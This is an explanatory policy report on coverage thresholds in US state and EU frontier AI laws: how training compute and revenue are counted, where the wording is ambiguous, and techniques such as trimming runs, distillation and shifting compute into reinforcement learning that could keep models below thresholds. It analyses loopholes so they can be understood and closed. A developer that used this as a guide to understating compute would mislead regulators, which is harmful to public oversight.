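# Avoiding coverage under frontier AI laws: compute, revenue and company-structure thresholds

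## How frontier AI laws decide whom they cover

Frontier AI laws place safety and transparency duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, the European Union's AI Act includes a comparable tier of rules, and members of the US Congress have proposed a federal version. Legislators have mainly used coverage thresholds to specify which developers must comply. The duties apply above a set level of, for example, the computation used to train a model or a company's yearly revenue.

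A numerical threshold is easy to apply, but it also lets developers see exactly where the duties begin. A company that does not want to publish its safety procedures or pay for an audit can try to organize its business to stay below the threshold, legally and without leaving the state. Whether it succeeds depends on what each statute counts, whose revenue it adds together, and whether a regulator can apply the duties to a developer below the threshold.

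Computation is usually measured in operations (often written FLOP, for floating-point operation), each of which is one arithmetic step. The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. If an AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour, which are round but realistic figures, a hundred thousand chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days, at a rental cost of about $140 million.

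### The laws as of December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026, according to *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a definition of "large" developer based on compute with one based on revenue. Descriptions of the Act from 2025 therefore give the wrong test for who is covered. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026.

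| Law | Compute test | Company test | Main duties | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, with affiliates, makes a developer "large" | All frontier developers: transparency report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days. Large ones also: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, regular reports on risks from internal use | January 1, 2026 |
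| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large ones also: disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | As in New York, but disclosure statement every year. Large ones also: yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
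| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | Presumption above 10^25 operations | None | Model evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

So far, only the California and EU rules are binding. Providers of models already on the EU market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirements for transparency reports, incident reports and disclosure statements take effect with the Act in January 2027. Only the safety framework and audit requirements start in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* accurately describes "many substantive compliance obligations" as beginning in 2028, but a reader could wrongly infer that little is required in 2027.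 From January 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarise risk assessments made under its safety framework, even though Illinois doesn't require it to have a framework until a year later. This gap will make little difference to a company that already has a framework for California.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a national, risk-based framework. It is still a bill, and it has its own company tiers. The federal government has also actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, so the state thresholds may not be permanent.

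For now, the three state statutes matter well beyond their own states. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy their frontier models in those states as well as everywhere else. A drawback of the harmonised definitions is that all three statutes use the same two thresholds, so a developer that gets below one of them has generally done so in all three states at once.

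### Compute first, then revenue

The state laws apply their tests in sequence, starting with the model. A frontier model is a foundation model (trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training, including later stages such as fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A person who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. In California and New York, the definition also counts computing power that the person "intends to use", so the law can cover a developer near the start of a large training run.

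Revenue only determines which frontier developers count as large frontier developers. A frontier developer qualifies if it and its affiliates (roughly, companies under the same control) together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

A software group with $40 billion in revenue whose biggest model used 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under any of the three laws, because revenue alone never brings a company under them. A start-up with $80 million in revenue and a model that used 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, covering, for example, the release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If its revenue rises to $600 million in 2027, from January 2028 it also has the duties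 the table lists for large developers, except that the Illinois audit duty begins 90 days after it first qualifies as large.

Most of the burden therefore falls on developers above the second threshold, and in New York so does most of the enforcement. The amendment, printed as Assembly bill A. 9449 (New York State Assembly, 2026) and passed as Senate bill S8828, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the penalty section refers to failures by "a large frontier developer". On that wording, a smaller frontier developer that never published its transparency report would have broken the law but would not face this penalty. No court or regulator has yet ruled on the point.

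The first layer also means that the main duties attach only to a developer's frontier models. If a large frontier developer makes a new model that took 8 × 10^25 operations, California does not require a transparency report for it, and SB 53 only encourages the developer to report incidents involving it. A developer might therefore try to keep either the whole company or a single model below a threshold. Even the biggest laboratories, which cannot realistically get under the revenue threshold, can try the second approach.

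The EU AI Act applies a single test, regardless of the company's revenue. Its systemic-risk tier covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them, but the provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The American statutes use the threshold itself as the definition, so there is no underlying capability standard to appeal to.

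### What the numbers stand for

Compute, which officials can measure, is a proxy for a model's capability and, through capability, for its danger, which they cannot measure well. A model does not become dangerous just by crossing the threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 is unusually open about this use of proxies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the statute's text, which requires a yearly review of its own definitions and includes the purpose of each. "Frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" should cover well-resourced developers, with revenue used as a proxy for their capacity to comply.

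Why not measure the real thing? The same review clause suggests an answer, because it lists what a good definition should offer. A developer should be able to tell before training begins whether the law will cover it. The determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. A test of dangerous capability does badly on the first of these, since nobody can run it on a model that does not exist yet, and experts disagree about how to run it afterwards. Compute does well on the first two. A developer plans its training budget months ahead and can work out the total from its chips and their running time. (Outside verification is harder, for reasons that come up below.)

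The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the figure to Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required reports on models above the same level. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure remains in state law.

Any proxy makes a rule over-inclusive, covering cases that don't present the problem it was written for, and under-inclusive, missing cases that do. SB 53 covers a mediocre general-purpose model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations, but not a better-designed model that used 5 × 10^25 and can help an amateur make a pathogen. The California legislature knowingly accepted under-inclusion. In its findings, it said it aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose catastrophic risk, in which case "additional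 legislation may be needed".

The revenue test also has errors, and it seems mostly to leave out developers that should be covered. By the rough arithmetic above, a developer that crosses the compute line today has spent about $140 million on a single training run, so it can probably afford to write a safety framework. Yet a laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing has no revenue under ordinary accounting, and so escapes most of the duties. In the legislature's defence, computation tends to get cheaper. As it does, poorer developers will cross the 10^26 line, and the revenue test will exempt more of them.

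The compute test will also become outdated as AI changes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which favours these laws' general approach, argues that lawmakers should start by requiring disclosure because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That seems reasonable for the duties a law imposes, but the same problem affects how the law defines its coverage, because a fixed number of operations is itself a prescriptive rule.

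### Exemption, efficiency, avoidance and evasion

Suppose that four developers each tell California that their newest model is not a frontier model.

The first is a small company that trained a model to answer dental patients' questions, using 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. The legislature meant to leave this company alone, so this is exemption and needs no fix. Statutes can also exempt groups explicitly, as New York's does for accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

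The second developer had budgeted 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but its researchers found a better way to filter the training data and got the same test results with 7 × 10^25. This put the model below SB 53's compute threshold, though they would have made the change even without the law because it saved the developer money.

The third developer also budgeted 1.2 × 10^26, but ended training at 9.9 × 10^25 solely to avoid the consequences of crossing the threshold, which its lawyers had pointed out. This is avoidance, which means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply. The developer has not lied or breached any duty.

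The fourth developer used 1.3 × 10^26 operations but left the reinforcement-learning stage out of its records, so they show a total of only 9 × 10^25. SB 53 expressly counts reinforcement learning, so the law's duties applied all along, and the developer engaged in evasion by hiding this.

The first three developers have the same status under the wording of the three state definitions. The compute test counts the operations that went into the model, regardless of why the developer stopped there. Telling efficiency from avoidance would require evidence of purpose, such as internal emails or a training plan that changed the week after a legal memo. The distinction may not matter much for public safety, since the second developer's model performs as well as one that the law would have covered, even though nobody did anything wrong. Avoidance is one source of the larger problem of under-inclusion,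 and a rule that caught every deliberate avoider would still miss the second developer's model.

Evasion is also hard to detect. The state laws do not list the number of operations used in training among the items a transparency report must include. Developers must give names, addresses, owners and contacts in their New York and Illinois disclosure statements, though the agencies can require more. A developer could therefore understate its compute without contradicting any public filing, and the truth may be most likely to come out through an employee who speaks up. The penalties are modest too. New York can charge a large frontier developer $1,000 for each day that it goes without a disclosure statement or leaves false information in it uncorrected, or $365,000 over a year. The attorney general's penalties are additional, but they are at most $1 million for a first violation, less than one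 per cent of the training cost calculated earlier.

A developer that stays silent is not necessarily evading the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package distribution service, and suggests that legal uncertainty about the scope of the EU reporting duty may be part of the reason. Developers near a threshold will have similar honest doubts about what they must count. The state laws make some allowance for honest error by exempting statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances from their bans on false statements about catastrophic risk.

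## What counts as training compute

Whether a model is above a compute threshold depends on how its developer estimates the operations and which operations the law counts. Estimating is mostly routine, but deciding what to count is harder because the three state laws address it in one sentence, while the EU has a detailed annex that differs from them on some points. What is counted can determine whether a model near 10^26 operations is above the threshold.

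### Two ways to estimate the total

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text that software has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the arithmetic for a single token. To process it, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more.

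The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for some "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P should be the number of active parameters. Take a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters and 5 × 10^13 training tokens:

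6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

If the model had 2 × 10^12 parameters in total and the developer mistakenly used that figure, the estimate would be ten times too high. Tokens count each time the model trains on them. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission treats as about 10 trillion tokens.

The alternative starts from the chips:

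C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak they achieved. If 50,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 run for 3 million seconds (about 35 days) at 40% utilisation, they also perform 6 × 10^25 operations. A developer can get N, L and H from invoices and data sheets, so most of the uncertainty is in U. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its examples, the same chips would perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations in the same time.

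The formula based on parameters has a weakness too. It leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, and that compute grows with the length of the text. Under the guidelines, a developer can ignore it if the model's parameters greatly outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in its input. This looks like a mistake, since any large model easily meets that condition. The condition should use the model's width, the number of values it holds for each token, instead of its parameter count. With standard attention, the omitted compute as a fraction of the formula's result is roughly the text length in tokens divided by 12 times the width. For a width of 16,000, this adds about 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and about 50% for texts of 96,000 tokens. A developer that trains its model on long chains of reasoning could therefore badly underestimate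 the compute used in that stage.

### How the state laws add up the stages

Training compute includes more than pre-training, which is the first and usually the largest stage. Suppose the developer of the 6 × 10^25 model uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it towards the attempts that score well. The total is then 9 × 10^25, still below the state threshold. A further round of 2 × 10^25 operations brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

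The state definitions add the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train it. California's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, starts with the compute for "the original training run". It then adds the compute for "any subsequent fine-tuning", for reinforcement learning and for "other material modifications" that the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. New York's original version also required the model's compute to have cost more than $100 million, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed this condition, so the test now depends only on the number of operations. The Illinois General Assembly's bill contains the same sentence, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort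 to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Act in matching terms.

No court or regulator has interpreted the sentence, so answers to the questions it leaves open rest on its wording alone.

Compute accumulates across versions of a model, so a developer can't reset the count by giving a new name to a version that starts from the old parameters. A model can also become a frontier model months after its release. If the developer in the example had released its model at 9 × 10^25 operations and done the last round of reinforcement learning later, the updated version would need a transparency report even though the original did not.

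Small updates could have the same effect. Fifty weekly updates of 4 × 10^23 operations each add up to 2 × 10^25, though each one is less than half a percent of the existing total. The phrase "other material modifications" suggests that the drafters regarded fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material in themselves, in which case every update counts. The phrase "any subsequent fine-tuning" supports this reading. A developer could reply that "material" limits the whole list, so updates this small can be left out. That reading seems weaker, and it would let a developer make a large change in small steps.

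Compute for reinforcement learning is hard to count because much of it goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. In the example, the 3 × 10^25 operations might consist of 1.2 × 10^25 to generate 3 × 10^13 tokens of attempts and 1.8 × 10^25 to train on half of them. If the second round has the same split, generation accounts for 2 × 10^25 operations across both. A developer that counted only the parameter updates would get 9 × 10^25 and conclude that the laws don't apply, but the full count is 1.1 × 10^26. The full count fits the wording better, since computing "for" reinforcement learning naturally includes generating the attempts the method requires.

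The wording is less helpful when several models share a base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses 8 × 10^24 to make a coding version and another 8 × 10^24 to make a medical version, so that each version totals 9.8 × 10^25. The state definitions count the computation used for a particular model, so both versions seem to fall below the threshold, even though the developer has used 1.06 × 10^26 operations altogether. The developer might then combine the two versions by averaging their parameters, which engineers call merging. The averaging takes almost no computation, but the merged model's abilities come from all 1.06 × 10^26 operations. The statutes have no rule for merging. They refer to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular, so a developer could argue for counting only one of the two versions. A regulator could answer that the statutes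 list what the total "shall include", which leaves room for other items.

Davis Polk, another law firm, summarises the New York total as covering original training runs and later training or fine-tuning of a preceding model. This is a fair summary, but it doesn't settle any of these cases. (Nor does the statutory sentence make clear who "the developer" is when one company trains a model and another fine-tunes it.)

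The US House of Representatives' proposed *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, copies the state formula but replaces "other material modifications" with "other substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Those changes may involve no training. The definition is also circular here, because it assumes the model is already a frontier model, which the compute count is supposed to determine.

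Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would still count because the bill names them, but other kinds of training might not. If the developer of the 9 × 10^25 model used 2 × 10^25 operations for further pre-training on new documents, the state laws would very probably count that as a material modification. Under the bill, the developer could object that it had changed the model and not its deployment. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the total as the original run plus "any subsequent substantial modification", which doesn't resolve the question. The bill requires the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, and these could resolve it.

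### The European counting rules

The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends this to activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model). In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them.

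The table compares the annex with the state wording. Entries marked "probably" or "unclear" are inferences from the texts, and no court or regulator has confirmed them.

| Item | California, New York, Illinois | Commission guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts generated for reinforcement learning | Probably counts | Probably counts |
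| Generating private synthetic data | Unclear | Counts, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Unclear | Need not count |
| Training behind merged or reused parameters | Unclear for merged models | Counts |
| Lost part of a training run | Unclear | Probably need not count |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | Probably does not count | Need not count |
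| Training a reward model | Unclear | Need not count |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Probably does not count | Need not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Unclear | Need not count |
| Low-precision arithmetic | No discount | No discount |
| Permitted error in the estimate | None stated | 30% |
| Notice to a regulator | No specific duty to send a compute estimate | Within two weeks |

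Synthetic data can add substantially to the total. Suppose that 10^13 of the training tokens in the running example came from the developer's earlier model, which also had 2 × 10^11 active parameters, and that the developer kept one generated token in five. Generating all 5 × 10^13 tokens took 2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's method counts all of these operations, because selecting the best fifth of the tokens required generating the rest. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the new model's total would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations instead of 9 × 10^25.

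That model is far above the European threshold of 10^25 on either count, but the two counts put it on opposite sides of the state laws' threshold of 10^26. A developer could reasonably argue that the state total covers only the training run, and that it made the data beforehand with a different model. But the laws count computing "for" the run, and the developer generated the data for no other purpose, so it is also reasonable to include the computing used to generate it.

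The Commission's rule counts compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on ten, the operations for all 100 count, but if the experiment fails and the developer discards all 100, none count, since the only benefit was what the researchers learned. Oddly, keeping a few samples from a mostly unsuccessful experiment brings all of the experiment's compute into the total.

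The exclusion for publicly accessible synthetic data is harder to defend. The Commission's reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text a developer has collected from the web, but a developer knows which data it generated itself. The annex's wording would let a developer generate a dataset, publish it and leave the computation used to generate it out of its total. Publishing would give competitors the data, which may discourage this, and the Commission might not accept publication for that purpose as genuine. The guidelines do not address this case.

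Unlike the state laws, the annex specifies how to count compute for merged models. A provider that combines existing parameters, or starts a new model from them, must include the computation that produced them. The guidelines may go further, because the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model throughout its "lifecycle", including work after release. The coding and medical versions described earlier could therefore be one model, with the operations for both counting towards its total even before they are merged. A developer with many specialised versions would have good reason to ask the Commission whether this reading is correct.

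The states might be stricter than the Commission about failed training. If a run goes wrong after 2 × 10^25 operations and the engineers restart it from a copy saved at 1.5 × 10^25, the lost 5 × 10^24 operations contribute nothing to the final model. The Commission's general rule would therefore seem to leave them out, although the annex's only specific example of failure concerns synthetic data. Under the state laws, they are arguably still part of "the original training run". If the developer instead abandons the run and starts again from scratch, the abandoned operations probably don't count towards the new model under either system, because they trained a different model.

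The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning, and to train a teacher model used in distillation. The annex does not mention the compute used to run a reward model, but the general rule would probably include it, because the scores shape what the model being trained learns.

The memory exclusion can remove a quarter of the operations a developer's chips perform from the count. During training, engineers often delete intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when needed. In its fullest form, this repeats the entire forward pass, so the chips do about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The pre-training run in the example would then take 8 × 10^25 operations on the chips, of which the Commission would count 6 × 10^25. The state laws refer to the computing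 power used to train the model, which could be read to include the repeated operations. A developer that estimates compute from chip-hours also has to check whether its utilisation figure includes the repeated work, since engineers differ on this.

The rules are clearer on numerical precision. Chips can work faster with less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The state definitions also make no reduction for lower precision, and they expressly cover both integer and floating-point operations.

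All this applies to the 10^25 threshold for systemic-risk models. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. For that figure, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which excludes synthetic data generation.

### Errors and notification

A provider may use any estimation method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, but it must document its assumptions. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 operations would meet this standard if the true total were anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

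The Act's presumption depends on the computation a provider actually used, so the 30% error allowance does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. The guidelines contain no promise that an honest underestimate will protect a provider. To be sure of staying under 10^25 despite a 30% error, a provider would have to keep its estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24. The state laws have no error allowance. The same caution under their 10^26 threshold would mean keeping the estimate below about 7.7 × 10^25. The model at 9 × 10^25 would be well above that limit and could have exceeded the threshold.

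Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once a model meets the compute threshold or it becomes known that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, because they have to allocate the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use.

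Suppose a provider plans to train a model using 8 × 10^24 operations and correctly sends no notice. Ten weeks into training, its managers approve 3 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning for the following month. The expected total is now 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider has two weeks from that decision to send notice, even though the compute used so far is still below the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tells providers to file through a secure platform called EU SEND.

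The provider can use the notification to argue that the model lacks the high-impact capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If it fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

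The notice creates a record that the state laws do not require. If a European provider miscounts but its estimate is still high enough to require notice, its method and assumptions are on file. A provider whose estimate is just below 10^25 files nothing, though it should still have internal records that the Commission can request.

### Companies that modify another company's model

The AI Act does not specify when a company that further trains an existing model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties. The Commission treats the company as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission uses compute as an indicator of such a change. The company normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

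If a systemic-risk model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold for modifications is 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 8 × 10^24 operations, about 27% of the original, does not take on a provider's duties for the modified model. A company that uses 1.2 × 10^25, or 40%, becomes the modified model's provider. Because the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and comply with the duties for systemic-risk models.

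If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model, the Commission replaces the original's total with the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so the company that used 8 × 10^24 operations would now be a provider, even though its training was the same. For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23. A modifier therefore benefits from learning the original's parameter and token counts, which would let it estimate the compute.

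The European Commission chose a relative limit because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data rises with the size of the model. A limit set at a fixed number of operations would cover modest changes to large models and miss extensive changes to small ones. The Commission also acknowledged that few modifications met the one-third criterion in 2025, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents modifiers who become providers as exceptional cases.

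The rule works less well for original models slightly below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Suppose a model was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The addition is about 31% of the original, so the modifier does not normally become a provider, even though the resulting model took 1.05 × 10^25 operations to train. If the modifier had added 3 × 10^24, or 37.5%, it would have become the provider and would have had to count the original training, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The same problem can arise for any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The Commission could still intervene, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission assesses each case individually, but a company relying on the numbers alone would expect to have no systemic-risk duties.

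The one-third rule applies only to a company that acts independently of the original provider. If the provider hires the company to do the training, the compute used counts toward the provider's total. When a company fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service, the Commission looks at who controls the model's parameters.

### Whether the rules changed in 2026

The July 2025 guidelines appear to be the current ones. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, April 28 and July 18, 2026, but these are probably mistakes. The content it describes, including the 10^23 figure, matches the 2025 text, and the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives a publication date of July 18, 2025 and lists no newer version. The Digital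 Omnibus, a 2026 regulation, amended the AI Act, but the changes Mayer Brown lists mostly concern high-risk systems and prohibited uses, and none alters the 10^25 presumption.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which tens of models were expected to exceed in the coming months. The Commission had not committed to updating it.

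The counting rules could change more easily than the Act. The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines, and it has warned that the list of excluded compute may change as technology develops. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the working paper the Commission consulted on in spring 2025 proposed a figure of 10^22 operations for a general-purpose model, which the final guidelines raised to 10^23. A developer planning a long training run just under 10^25 operations therefore has to allow for the Commission counting the same work differently by the time the model is ready.

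## Training a model just below the threshold

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to stop training before reaching it. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that developers gain little by this, because a model trained with less compute will generally be less capable and so less dangerous. Their argument has four premises:

1. For a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a higher loss, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts text.
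2. A higher loss generally means weaker capabilities.
3. A less capable model generally poses less risk.
4. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, but they arrive gradually through ordinary research, and a developer can't produce them on demand to escape a law.

If all four hold, a developer that stays below the compute threshold also roughly achieves the law's purpose. Heim and Koessler contrast this with a threshold based on test scores, where a developer could train a model to do badly on the test while keeping the ability it measures.

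Even if the premises are true, the argument is much stronger against large cuts in compute than small ones. Capability rises smoothly with compute, while legal duties start all at once at 10^26 operations. Halving a training run may greatly reduce a model's capability, but trimming it by a few percent reduces capability very little and removes the same duties. Small cuts do little harm to the law's purpose, though, because a model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations is about as risky as one at 10^26, and the legislature had to draw the line somewhere. A model that stays below the line but performs like one well above it is a more serious problem.

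### How well the premises have held up

The first premise assumes that the training algorithm stays fixed, but developers change it. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms, and he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

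Heim and Koessler anticipated this and called it natural progress, distinct from circumvention. But a rich developer can buy such progress. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, while its total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Experiments that only teach researchers something don't count under the European Commission's guidelines, and probably don't under the state laws. A developer facing a threshold can therefore spend more on finding an efficient training method and less on the run that the law measures. (Epoch AI puts OpenAI's choice down to market pressure, and nothing suggests that regulation played a part.)

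Many algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale, which helps Heim and Koessler's argument. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers: a technique might save only about 10% of compute at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that cut its training compute to a hundredth would therefore lose some of the benefit of its algorithms, but one that cut it to nine tenths would keep nearly all of it.

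Better data has a similar effect to better algorithms, and developers increasingly use models to make it. An essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small language model, took compute equal to about a quarter of its pre-training budget. The data came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Kimi K2's developers used models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and grading rules. The state laws leave it unclear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, so a model's legal total may omit some of the compute behind its abilities.

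Post-training has changed the most since 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of. They cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, but doubted that it would let models skip several generations of scaling.

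The Epoch AI essay treats OpenAI's o1 as GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which is a guess, and estimates that the addition probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Some of this gain came from letting the model reason for longer when answering. Spending the same extra compute on more pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

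So the states were right to count reinforcement learning. But they count every operation equally, so a developer with a budget of 9.5 × 10^25 operations can move some from pre-training to reinforcement learning and get a better model without raising the total that counts under the law. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months when the essay appeared, so developers had plenty of reason to do this even without a threshold.

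Less capability does not necessarily mean less risk. A model trained with less compute is often smaller and cheaper to run, so more people may use it, and Heim and Koessler treat wide use as a source of risk. They also call compute a very crude proxy and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter before testing what a model can do. The state laws have no second filter for models below the threshold.

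### Four techniques for getting more from less

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold. The paper discusses President Biden's executive order, the EU AI Act and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The last column below applies those techniques to the state laws now in force or enacted. Its entries are inferred from the laws' wording, and no court or regulator has confirmed them.

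| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed fix | State definitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 14.4% more compute lowers loss by 2% | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | All of it counts |
| Reusing an earlier model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less compute | Cover the new model if its teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | Unclear whether the teacher's compute counts |
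| Expanding a smaller model | 20–76% less compute | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | Both stages count, with no adjustment for the saving |
| More compute per answer | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 100 times the training compute | Add the equivalent training compute to the total | Does not count |

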